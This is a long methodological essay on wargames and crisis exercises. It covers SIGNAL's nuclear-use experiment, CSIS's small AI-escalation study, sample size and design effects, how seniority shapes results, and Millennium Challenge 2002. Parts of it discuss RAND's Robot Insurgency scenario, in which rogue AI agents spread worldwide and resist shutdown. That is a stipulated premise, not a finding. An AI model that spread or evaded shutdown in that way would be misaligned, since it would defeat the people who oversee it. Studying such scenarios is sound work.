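In the online game SIGNAL, three live players compete for territory and resources. Fixed rules settle every move, so the game needs no white cell to judge the results and can run hundreds of times. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it in *Evidence of the unthinkable* to study tailored nuclear weapons, which have a particular limited effect, such as a small blast or a pulse that disables electronics. Supporters say these weapons strengthen deterrence by giving a state a credible response to a limited attack. Critics fear leaders would be more willing to use them.

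Two of the three players had nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only large ones, and in 216 they had tailored ones as well. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, asking what their leader should do in three situations like those in the game: a rival building a base nearby, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat.

To compare the groups, Reddie and Goldblum fitted a model in which the probability of nuclear use, *p*, depends on whether tailored weapons are available (*x* = 1) or not (*x* = 0):

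log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*

In the game, somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games, with or without tailored weapons (*b*₀ = 0.981, *b*₁ = 0.021). In the survey, tailored weapons raised the share of respondents recommending nuclear use from 33 to 64 per cent (*b*₀ = −0.722, *b*₁ = 1.316). Judging by the standard errors, tailored weapons multiplied the odds of nuclear use by 0.7 to 1.6 in the game and by 2.1 to 6.6 in the survey. These ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement between the two methods is probably not due to chance.

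Reddie and Goldblum leave the reasons for the disagreement to further study. One possible reason is a weakness of surveys that Reddie described before the SIGNAL results were in. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), he said that people answering a survey have "no skin in the game". They gain or lose nothing by their answers, while a player has a position to defend. Some of the survey's results fit this explanation. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and the effect of tailored weapons weakened as the analysis narrowed from any recommendation to the top five, the top three and finally the first choice, where it was no longer significant.

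But the survey and the game also differed in other ways. The survey measured one person's advice, while the game measured whether either of two armed rivals used any nuclear weapon in up to five rounds. Players also knew which round was the last, so they could attack in it without fear of revenge. With that round excluded, the rate of nuclear use was about 61 per cent without tailored weapons and 66 per cent with them. That difference isn't significant either, but it is larger than the difference across all rounds, so the last round may have hidden a small effect.

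The high level of nuclear use in SIGNAL also needs explaining, since only 9 per cent of teams in the International Crisis War Game used nuclear weapons in the more dangerous scenario. SIGNAL's designers set no penalty or moral rule against nuclear use because they wanted players to create their own, and a nuclear strike cost about as much as other military moves. Letchford and colleagues saw some players ignore the goals, provoke others for fun or fire nuclear weapons at random. SIGNAL's players also decide alone, whereas a player in the International Crisis War Game who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

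As with RAND's two games of the 1950s, the design strongly affects how often players use nuclear weapons, so neither 73 nor 9 per cent is an estimate of what governments would do. An experiment can still measure a difference between two versions of the same game, because the peculiarities of the design affect both. But that difference may also depend on the design. If most players are already willing to use large nuclear weapons, there is less room for small ones to increase nuclear use.

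### How much can 29 players show?

The experiment most relevant to worries about AI comes from CSIS, which also ran the Red Kraken game for Congress. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose treaty ally is in a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival. Organisers randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms. One group received an intelligence estimate describing how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how much it had or how it was using it.

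Purple followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a crisis to limited missile strikes and then to attacks on Green's own bases, satellites and early-warning radars. Players chose their responses from a menu of 24 options. They also said which part of Purple's military network they would attack and estimated how likely their response was to lead to nuclear war.

On most measures, CSIS found no significant difference between the groups. They used a similar mix of diplomacy, economic pressure and force in the first round, chose similar targets and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. The one exception came in the third round, when players who didn't know Purple's level of AI capability chose a more aggressive conventional response, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities did not change how players managed the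 crisis, and that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

The design cannot support the second conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. The experiment tested whether knowing more about that AI mattered. To find out whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous, CSIS would need a group whose rival had no AI, and it suggests this for future research.

Even the narrower conclusion needs more players. Suppose that half the players in one group would choose a forceful response, and 70 per cent in the other. That would be an important difference. The number needed in each group to detect it reliably is approximately

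*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. With 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 people in each group.

CSIS had groups of 14 or 15. With groups of 14, if the true rates were 50 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true difference would have to be between 40 and 50 percentage points, for example 50 per cent in one group and 92 per cent in the other. Seven forceful responses out of 14 in one room and ten out of 14 in the other would be consistent with anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 57. Finding no significant difference in such a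 small sample is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

The one significant result is uncertain for a different reason. CSIS describes at least six comparisons between the groups. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. The third-round result could therefore be a false alarm, although the players' discussions suggest a plausible explanation for it. It would be a good hypothesis to test in a larger experiment.

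### When players hear each other

These calculations assume that 29 players provide 29 independent answers. But the CSIS players discussed the crisis in their groups, and one persuasive person can move a whole room. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*m* is the number of people in a room, and *ρ* measures how alike their answers are, from 0 if they agree no more than people in different rooms to 1 if they all give the same answer. Dividing the number of players by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. CSIS does not say how many rooms it used, so the table shows the result for rooms of seven (two rooms for each exercise) and rooms of 14 (one room for each version of the game).

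| *ρ* | 29 players in rooms of 7 are worth | 29 players in rooms of 14 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |

Nobody has published a value of *ρ* for these games, but even a modest one raises the number of players needed. With rooms of seven and *ρ* at 0.1, the design effect is 1.6, so the 90 people per group become 144, or 21 rooms for each version. The two versions together would need almost 300 experienced officials, ten times as many as CSIS had. If each version had only one room, no number of players would be enough, because any difference between the versions might be due to the facilitator or to one loud player.

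Treating players' choices as independent can make a wargame's results look stronger than they are. In the CSIS results, players who didn't know how much AI Purple had were more likely to choose moderately forceful options in the first round. They made 23 choices (60 per cent) at the third of six levels of escalation, against 14 (36 per cent) in the other group. If every choice were independent, chance would produce such a gap only about 3 per cent of the time. But each player made three choices after a shared discussion, and even a small allowance for this, a design effect of 1.3, makes the gap no longer statistically significant. CSIS mentions the pattern as a sign that knowledge about AI might affect escalation, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

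SIGNAL's published figures show a similar problem. Reddie and Goldblum analyse nuclear use across 425 games, then across the 850 players with nuclear weapons. The coefficient is 0.021 both times, but the standard error falls by a factor of √2, from 0.218 to 0.154. This would happen if they had entered each game's outcome twice, once for each nuclear player. With *m* = 2 and *ρ* = 1, the design effect is 2, so 850 players provide no more information than 425 games. The effect is statistically insignificant in both analyses, so the conclusion doesn't change.

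Lin-Greenberg counts each team as one observation because people make crisis decisions in groups, so his 28 players give him seven observations. Schneider and colleagues do the same for their teams' plans, so the sample size for their main results is 115 teams rather than 580 players. Organisers could get more independent answers by keeping players apart, but they would no longer be studying how a cabinet decides.

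### Art or science?

Some people in the field see wargame design as a craft, in which an experienced designer builds a game around one problem and the value lies in what the players come to understand. Others want games to work like laboratory experiments, and they can be blunt about the craft tradition. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) says that "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted advances in social science. *Experimental Wargaming and Emerging Military Capabilities in the NATO Context* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2020) asks how to turn design from "an artisanal process" into a more automated one.

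Critics of traditional wargames mainly complain that designers hardly ever repeat a game with the same scenario and starting conditions, so a sponsor may draw a firm conclusion from one group's decisions when a second group might have done the opposite.

Defenders of realism can reply that a well-controlled game may leave out what matters most. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that players at RAND in the 1950s began to reflect on the ethics of nuclear war because they were physically playing the game together, and contrasts this with the computer-based games that followed. Letchford and colleagues accept part of this criticism of their game, SIGNAL. They say it lacks the realism of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar offers, and they present it as an addition to those formats.

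Immersion can also improve an experiment. Schneider and colleagues put the same questions about the scenario to people who had played an online version of their game and to people who had only read it in a survey. Among the players, 97.5 per cent answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of the survey group. If more than a quarter of respondents haven't understood the situation, their answers are a poor test of any theory about it.

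Complexity makes it harder for a wargame to test a claim. Early SIGNAL players made poor choices because they hadn't grasped the rules, so the designers added tutorials and a practice round, even though this left less time for collecting data. They also left out realistic timing, so building a town takes as long as firing a missile. This makes cause and effect easier to follow, but SIGNAL cannot test claims about speed, one of the main worries about AI in war.

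Whether to use open play or an experiment depends on the claim. One game is enough to refute the claim that no sensible person would hand nuclear launch authority to a machine, if a sensible person does it. Testing a claim that a technology makes escalation more likely takes many games with and without the technology, because the claim is about frequency. Open play is better for discovering possibilities, but an experiment can leave some room for it. Because teams in the International Crisis War Game could write their plans in their own words, they invented exploits they had not been given. The researchers had not expected teams to be so confident in the exploit, and they now want to test how that confidence changes with the wording of the handout.

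Running a game a thousand times gives a more precise estimate of how people behave in its scenario, but if the scenario is unrealistic, the estimate may not apply to real situations. Experimenters also tend to recruit people who are easy to find in large numbers, such as students and online workers, who may not make decisions as officials do. Some now use language models as players to make repetition even cheaper.

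Lakkaraju and Reddie propose checking experimental games against surveys, computer models and historical data on conflicts. SIGNAL has already been compared with a survey, which gave a different answer. Without a real case, researchers can't tell which was closer to the truth. Claims about technologies already in use are easier to check against real events. Lin-Greenberg could cite the Turkish incidents and a 2019 case in which Iran shot down an American drone and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. There are no such cases for AI that nobody has built yet.

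## How do senior and junior participants shape the conclusions?

Most exercises study decisions that ministers, generals and senior officials would make, so some organisers use an elite sample of people who hold or have held such posts. Seniority can influence the conclusions by affecting whom organisers invite, whom the other players listen to, and whose views the analysts write down.

### Whom to invite

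The basic case for elite samples is that a theory about policymakers needs testing on policymakers, as Simone Dietrich, Heidi Hardt and Haley Swedlund argue on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. They add that an official who would give a politically safe answer in an interview may reveal more when responding to an invented case.

Wargame organisers probably gain even more from tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and seldom write down. A former deputy secretary knows which orders a department will delay and whom to call first. Participants in Robot Insurgency doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. That doubt carries more weight from someone who has tried to get several agencies to act quickly than from an outsider.

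Senior participants are scarce and busy, so samples are small. Dietrich and her co-authors doubt that researchers can ever draw a fully random sample of them. When the group is small and well defined, a researcher can approach all of it, as Hardt did with the 28 national delegations at NATO. Nobody has a comparable list of the people who would handle an AI crisis. Many officials also cannot accept payment, and one asked the researchers, "if I participate, what can you do for me?" If researchers offer knowledge about the subject as the reward, the officials who accept will probably be those who already care about it.

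Senior players may also have a policy to defend. According to the Hoover Institution, the most senior members of the Johnson administration played the Sigma games of 1964. In the first, the United States failed to defeat the Viet Cong and became stuck in a years-long war with more than 500,000 American troops. Advocates of strategic bombing, such as General Curtis LeMay, complained that the control team had misjudged its effects, and those who preferred gradual escalation disliked the result too. The Hoover Institution says a second game that September had a very similar result.

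LeMay's complaint was partly fair, because the control team did decide how well bombing worked. He also knew far more about bombing than most players. The career that gave him this expertise also gave him a stake in how effective bombing was judged to be, so an organiser who invites someone like him for the expertise brings in that stake too.

### Do senior people decide differently?

*Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World* (Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, 2006) reports an experiment in which military officers and students were given the same counterterrorism problem. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90 per cent of the officers recommended action. The officers were also more willing to accept a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. A game played by students would therefore have understated how often officers recommend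 action. But the officers differed from the students in profession and training as well as experience, so the gap isn't necessarily an effect of seniority.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer found much less difference when he combined 26 studies. In each, researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary citizens or another convenient group. He compared how much each group's answers changed when the researchers changed some feature of the question:

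*D* = (*e*₁ − *e*₀) − (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

Here *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the elites' average answers with and without the feature, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ are the citizens'. *D* was statistically significant in 39 of 162 such comparisons, and in only 19 (12 per cent) after a correction for the number of tests.

Kertzer's result and that of the officers' experiment can both be right. Suppose 80 per cent of officers would recommend force after losing a crewed aircraft and 60 per cent after losing a drone, while the figures for students are 50 and 30. The officers are far more willing to use force, but replacing the crewed aircraft with a drone lowers both groups' figures by 20 points, so *D* is zero. In that case, students could stand in for officers in an experiment on what drones change, but not in an exercise meant to estimate how often officers would use force.

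Even the first of those uses is less safe than the 12 per cent suggests. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, removed 23 comparisons that they did not consider real political treatments and pooled similar ones, which raised the figure to 23 per cent. They also found that only 28 of the features had a significant effect on citizens' answers, and only 30 on elites'. If a feature affects nobody, the two groups will appear to respond alike however differently they think. Among the 30 that did affect elites, elites and citizens responded differently in 63 per cent of cases. That figure is probably too high, because selecting features with large measured effects on elites favours those where chance exaggerated the effect. Still, most of the agreement Kertzer found may come from experiments that didn't change either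 group's answers.

Kertzer also compared elite and public attitudes, using foreign policy surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' opinions across questions was as low as 0.38 in one year, but after he adjusted for demographic characteristics it was at least 0.76 in every year. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the gaps to "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise. The blog says more bluntly that elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group. A high correlation shows only that the two groups rank policies similarly, and one could still be more hawkish on every question. But if Kertzer is right, replacing a senior official with a junior one from the same background may change an exercise less than organisers expect.

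What participants have at stake may matter more than their rank. In five experiments, Bram, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, found local politicians, state legislators and members of the public similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. This willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, people who felt especially threatened by their opponents, and politicians in highly competitive districts.

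Experience is also a weak reason to trust someone's portrayal of an adversary. A senior American official who understands how the US government makes decisions may still be a poor choice to play China. *Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* compares 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices of decisions in eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. The more experienced experts were no more accurate than the rest.

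Wargames themselves offer little evidence on how seniority shapes the conclusions. In the International Crisis War Game, 56 per cent of players were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and 18 per cent were students or at entry level. Schneider and colleagues leave the effect of expertise to future research, but the published team counts allow a rough check. In the second scenario, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 teams without one. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

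Age shows a stronger pattern, with older teams more likely to put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario. Two of the 13 teams with an average age in the twenties did so, compared with 11 of the 23 teams averaging 50 or more, and the teams in between fell in the middle. A trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in 20. It mostly disappeared in the second scenario, when about four-fifths of all teams went on alert. Age is only a rough stand-in for seniority, and the pattern may partly reflect where people played, since seven of the 12 teams in Argentina went on alert in the first scenario and none of the seven at Tufts University did.

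### Who is heard in the room

An organiser can invite a good mixture of people and still hear mainly from the most senior one. Suppose 11 people are deciding which of two suspects carried out an attack, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they write down their answers independently, the majority will be right 75 per cent of the time. If the most senior person speaks first and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of repeating that answer, the majority will be right 62 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the senior person alone.

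The group will also look more united than it is. On average, about five of the ten others privately agree with the senior person, but between seven and eight will say they do, so a notetaker would record a clear consensus.

The 50 per cent is an assumption, and deference isn't always harmful. If the senior person were right 80 per cent of the time and everyone else 60 per cent, the group would do about equally well with or without deference. Its effect depends on whether seniority brings better judgement on the question being discussed, which is doubtful when the question is how an AI agent spreads between data centres.

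Deference to senior participants does less damage when the exercise produces a list. One person who speaks up can add an item to RAND's lists of capabilities, even if the rest of the room would have voted against it. In a game where each team submits a single plan, that person's idea may be left out.

Senior people can also change the game itself. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) says the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor all have the power to do this. Downes-Martin, who has worked on wargames for more than 30 years and taught at the US Naval War College, argues that these groups usually know little about game design. Those who once did have probably lost the skill, because people who return to specialist work after a long period in management rarely do it as well as before. Past success also tends to make senior people overconfident about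 controlling events. If they have a preferred answer or a career at stake, changing the design is a conflict of interest.

He gives an example of each:

- **Superiors.** During a major wargame, one of the director's superiors and a member of the sponsor's staff insisted on changing the design, over the director's detailed objections. The sponsor lost information it needed, and nobody could properly compare results from before and after the change.
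- **Senior players.** A retired three-star officer who was leading a cell redesigned the game while it was under way. This seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored it.
- **Sponsors.** A sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what their chief's most important objective was, and saw no need for him to meet the chief. He insisted, and the sponsor flatly contradicted them.

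In the last case, subordinates nearly caused the problem by speaking for a senior person who wasn't there. Downes-Martin's main remedy is therefore a personal interview with the sponsor, lasting about an hour, before design work begins. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why, why the sponsor doesn't already have it, and when the sponsor will leave the post. The departure date sets a deadline, because a successor may have no use for the results. The director then writes a short statement of objectives for the sponsor to sign.

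He advises directors to recruit senior players early, explain the design to them, adopt their good suggestions and replace any who won't agree to play the game as designed. If a senior player still tries to change the game during play, the director should explain the harm and, if necessary, stop the game and consult the sponsor. If the director's superiors order the change, the director should make it and record its source and likely effects in the game report.

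One experienced designer saw all of these examples, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. A senior player may also be right that a design is faulty. Recording the change helps either way, because readers can judge it for themselves. Standing up to a senior player is less reliable, because the director needs support from superiors, who may be interfering themselves.

### Four groups, one script

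RAND ran Robot Insurgency with four very different groups. Smith and colleagues classify the participants as follows:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
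| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Principals are people at the top of government, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. Run 3 had nine junior analysts and no principals, while run 4 had three principals, eight government staff and no analysts. Comparing the two runs may not be a reliable test of how rank affects an exercise.

If run 4 had recommended something that run 3 had not, the greater seniority of its participants would be only one possible explanation. They had also all worked in government, and might have known about a legal obstacle or a forgotten plan. They might have known less about AI, too. RAND chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI and its policy implications, but invited some officials because AGI might affect their agencies. RAND had also adjusted the script between runs, which might have changed the recommendations.

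The categories combine rank with employer, and none of them measures technical knowledge. "Staff" covers both mid-level and senior civil servants, some of whom may have handled more crises than a political appointee has. A junior analyst might specialize in the kind of AI agent that the scenario describes. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021), a study of a cybersecurity game, had the same difficulty. It had only a broad description of each player's job, so it had to assume that this reflected experience and could not identify who regularly made high-risk decisions at work.

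RAND did not assign people to groups at random. It started with officials whose offices dealt with AI, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed recommendations from invitees and its own AI policy experts. It scheduled a run when it was confident of getting at least ten people with varied backgrounds. Recommendations are a sensible way to find well-informed people, but they tend to bring in people who already know one another and perhaps think alike.

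Smith and colleagues do not break down their findings by rank or say which runs raised a given point. For example, participants discussed the public's reaction in two of the four runs. If those were runs 2 and 4, which each had three principals, the concern might come from people who have had to answer to the public. That explanation would look wrong if they were runs 1 and 3, where most participants were analysts.

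The points raised in all four runs are more informative, because one group had no principals and another had no analysts. The need to know who launched the attack, the doubts about a wide shutdown and the wish for a back channel to China therefore did not depend on having either kind of participant present. But all four groups faced much the same script, which may have prompted the same remarks from almost anyone.

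The count of runs also doesn't show how many people held a view. When Smith and colleagues write that "at least some participants" in every run thought that defence against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, the total could be four people or 40. RAND analysts then decided which judgements had been most critical. They may have given more weight to a remark from a former deputy secretary than to the same remark from a junior analyst, or they may have found the participating analysts more persuasive because some were colleagues. Without knowing who said what, a reader can't check for either bias. Participants may speak more frankly when nobody will quote them by name, but the notes could still record whether a point came from an official or an analyst.

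### What juniors know about AI

A junior participant may understand AI better than anyone else present, especially if the senior people last did technical work many years ago. Junior people have also had less time to build a programme or defend a policy in public, so they should find it easier to conclude that the policy has failed. But they also have careers to think about, and the nine junior analysts in run 3 sat with two senior analysts whose good opinion might matter to them more than a minister's.

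Junior participants also know less about how governments work. The group in run 3 played the Principals Committee, though none of them had been a principal. Their discussion could still produce useful questions about a rogue AI, but it is weak evidence about what a real defence secretary would recommend.

Organisers can't rely on players to say when they don't know enough to judge a question. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) cites research in which the least competent quarter of people tended to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. Part of this is a statistical effect. Even if everyone guessed their own position at random, the worst performers would overrate themselves on average, because they have little room to guess too low. The most competent people tend to overrate their colleagues, and this finding may matter more for juniors. A junior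 specialist may not point out a technical mistake because they assume everyone else has noticed it.

Downes-Martin raises the question of players' expertise because wargames often deal with new concepts. Experts in a concept can explore how best to use it and where it might fail, while players who don't understand it can only demonstrate how people like them would handle it. A game with non-experts may be more realistic if the ministers in a real crisis would not understand AI either, but the organisers need to know which kind of game they have run. RAND has an expert brief each group and answer questions, which narrows the gap in knowledge but also gives everyone the same expert's opinion.

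### Reducing the effects of rank

The quickest remedy is to ask everyone to write down an answer before anyone speaks. In a two-hour exercise with two discussions, five minutes of writing before each would take ten minutes in total. The notes would include views that nobody raised aloud, and organisers could count how many people moved towards the most senior speaker's view. Some of those people would have been persuaded by a good argument rather than deferring to rank. To tell the difference, organisers could randomly choose the runs in which the senior person speaks first.

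The International Crisis War Game surveyed players individually after each scenario, and the surveys recorded some opinions that the team plans left out. One player had wanted to disable the rival's ability to retaliate and then "overwhelm them with our nuke", but the team overruled the idea. Surveys taken after the team has decided are less useful for detecting deference, because by then a player may have adopted the group's view.

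Asking junior participants to speak first is easy, but it helps less if they already know what their seniors think, so it is likely to work better among people from different organisations. Facilitators would also have to decide who counts as senior. In a discussion of AI, a famous researcher with no government rank could have more influence than a deputy secretary.

Putting senior and junior participants in separate cells would give juniors more freedom, but it would prevent the exchange that makes a mixed group useful. Someone who knows how a model could copy itself needs to talk to someone who knows who can order a data centre to close. RAND similarly wanted technical and non-technical policymakers together, to reflect the mix of people who might respond to a real crisis. Dividing 13 people would also leave groups of six and seven, well below the ten that RAND's format requires. A compromise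 would be to separate seniors and juniors for the first turn and bring them together for the second.

To measure the effect of rank, organisers need parallel runs of the same script, some with senior people and some with juniors who have similar employers and knowledge of AI. Four runs are too few, because if two of the four groups raised an issue, chance alone would make those the two senior groups one time in six. With three groups of each kind, the chance of the same complete split falls to one in 20, and with four of each to one in 70. Detecting a less complete difference would take many more runs.

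Comparing senior and junior players also requires keeping the format the same. The Project on Nuclear Gaming, which developed SIGNAL, planned a tabletop exercise for elite players, a board game for knowledgeable and expert players, and an online game for anyone. This is a sensible way to use scarce officials, but a control team adjudicates the tabletop exercise while fixed rules decide the board game, so if the elites behaved differently, the format might be the reason.

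Organisers can also make better use of disagreement. In War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*, Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, advises the white cell to record every dispute that debate doesn't settle and to set aside time for objections. He also wants advisers to argue in front of the decision-maker, because people make more careful claims when they expect a challenge. Juniors may hesitate to challenge anyone in front of their boss, so these arguments would work best after everyone has written down an answer.

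Nagle points out that high-ranking participants make a game harder to repeat, since organisers must find another gap in the participants' diaries. An organiser may therefore have to choose between one run with ministers and several with their staff. Slower games might avoid this choice. The UK Fight Club, a wargaming organisation, ran a six-week online game for 60 people in six time zones, in which teams prepared their moves when they had time. Senior players could fit such a game around their work, and juniors would have time to research an objection before making it.

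RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again. If notetakers record each speaker's rank, employer and knowledge of AI, RAND can start to compare how people with different backgrounds respond to the same crisis, without recruiting more participants.

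## How can an exercise mistake assumptions for findings?

Robot Insurgency stipulated that rogue AI agents spread around the world within a week. The participants already knew that most AI expertise is in private companies. During the discussion, they concluded that they could not both confront China and ask for its help. Only that conclusion came out of the exercise, but a careless summary could present all three as findings.

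Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. They are careful to add that this was because of how far the agents had spread in the scenario, which the designers had stipulated. A journalist or ministerial briefing that leaves out this explanation presents the designers' choice as a finding about rogue AI.

Even a result that emerges during play may be a by-product of the game. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla et al., 2004), a study by CNA and the US Naval War College, includes an essay in which Robert Rubel of the College gives an example. In one large game, computer models fed a shared map of the battle. A single symbol sometimes stood for several enemy units, and overworked umpires announced some enemy losses by text chat without removing the units from the map. Commanders noticed the mismatch and stopped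 trusting the map altogether. An analyst who knew only how they had behaved might have concluded that commanders distrust shared maps in general, rather than that the errors in this map had caused the distrust.

The study uses "pathology" for anything that stops a game from meeting realistic objectives. It looks for pathologies in ten elements of a game, including the scenario, the models, the players and the analysis. Its list of pathologies began with experienced designers' memories of games that had gone wrong, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

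### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that Congress ordered and US Joint Forces Command held from 24 July to 15 August 2002. About 13,500 service members took part, in live manoeuvres and through 42 linked computer models. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars faster through better information and planning. The scenario was set in 2007. Blue was an American task force, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led red as a rogue commander in an unnamed Middle Eastern country. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, promised free play and said that red "has the ability to win here".

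Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes the exercise from both sides. Blue sent red an eight-point ultimatum whose last point demanded surrender. The Bush administration had recently announced a pre-emption doctrine, so Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. His forces fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. They sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what Van Riper remembered as five or ten minutes.

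Kernan had real troops waiting at several bases to practise a landing, and he could use the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. He told the control staff to refloat the ships. Van Riper set out what happened next in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon declassified part of this report in 2024, 11 years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) asked for it. According to Van Riper:

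- The controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They had based the losses on the minimum number of ships that blue needed to continue.
- From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that blue could find and destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived.
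- On 5 August, blue lacked the forces to attack four defended islands, so the controllers told red to script a surrender on two of them.
- Blue could not find the red commander, so the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

Blue also had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field by 2007. It fired 67 more missiles of one type than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper, who had stepped down as red's commander six days into the exercise, warned against drawing any conclusions from the success of blue's missile defence.

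Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, defended themselves at a press conference, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said Van Riper had treated an experiment on concepts as if it were an ordinary exercise. He also said the first attack had depended on a quirk of the models. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet there too, although the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The simulated ships' defences had been firing at civilian traffic, so the organisers had switched some off. Kernan denied that the command had decided the results in advance, and said it was recommending only two of its four main concepts for now.

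Much of this defence is reasonable. If the command had stopped after the first defeat, it would have wasted the troops' time and left most of its concepts untested. Kernan's explanation also makes the sinking of 19 ships weak evidence of what would happen to a real fleet. Van Riper's report answers part of that explanation. Blue's defences could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the model, but when a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from those missiles, the total fell by only one ship. The recalculation does not correct for the fleet's position or for the other defences that were off.

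The evidence is stronger for a less dramatic finding, that blue's staff did not see the attack coming, a failure that the software's placement of the ships does not explain. One of the concepts, operational net assessment, was supposed to combine intelligence from many sources so that the staff could anticipate the enemy. An intelligence summary dated 15 July had noted that red seemed to be practising simultaneous missile strikes on a valuable ship. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, said the staff had "absolutely no idea" about the strike, although blue's commander had sensed it.

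Blue's later victory is much weaker evidence. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, U.S. Joint Forces Command admitted that the controllers had restricted red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Yet the command also called the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". A scripted landing can still test some things, such as communications. Kernan praised a system that kept the blue commander in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while he was in the air, and the restrictions on red hardly affect that result. But a scripted landing cannot show that blue's concepts would defeat an enemy who fights back.

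Weuve and colleagues say a game has a preordained outcome if "playing to win" breaks it, and Van Riper's first move fits that description well. But he wasn't a neutral witness. According to Zenko, Van Riper already considered the new concepts dangerous and wanted to expose their shortcomings.

### Conclusions chosen in advance

Van Riper's distrust went back to an earlier exercise, Unified Vision 2001. Controllers told him that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find the missiles. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concept of effects-based operations, which combines military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure. Because the exercise assumed that the sensors would succeed, their success could not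 be evidence for anything that relied on it.

In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) blame the command's organisation. Independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts after studying smaller trials of them, and the command replaced those analysts with its own. In Millennium Challenge, the staff responsible for the concepts oversaw all three cells and ran the analysis. Anderson was on the red team, so he is not a neutral witness, but the conflict of interest he describes would be a problem even if everyone involved were honest. He and Dilegge advise organisers never to claim that a single game has validated anything.

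### Disputed premises and the pressure to act

Some players argue with the premise instead of playing. Weuve and colleagues treat this as a pathology and often attribute it to poor communication between players and staff. Rubel's essay shows that the players may be right. In a game for war-college students, the commanders of blue's aircraft kept complaining about the results of their missions. After a long search, the staff found that their RAND simulation made American tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effective at night. The figure dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and nobody had updated it.

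A facilitator can't investigate every objection during a two-hour exercise. But if a participant in an AI exercise says that agents could not seize factories within a week, the facilitator can record the objection, ask the participant to accept the premise for now, and have someone check it later. Otherwise the participant who knows the most may look like a difficult player.

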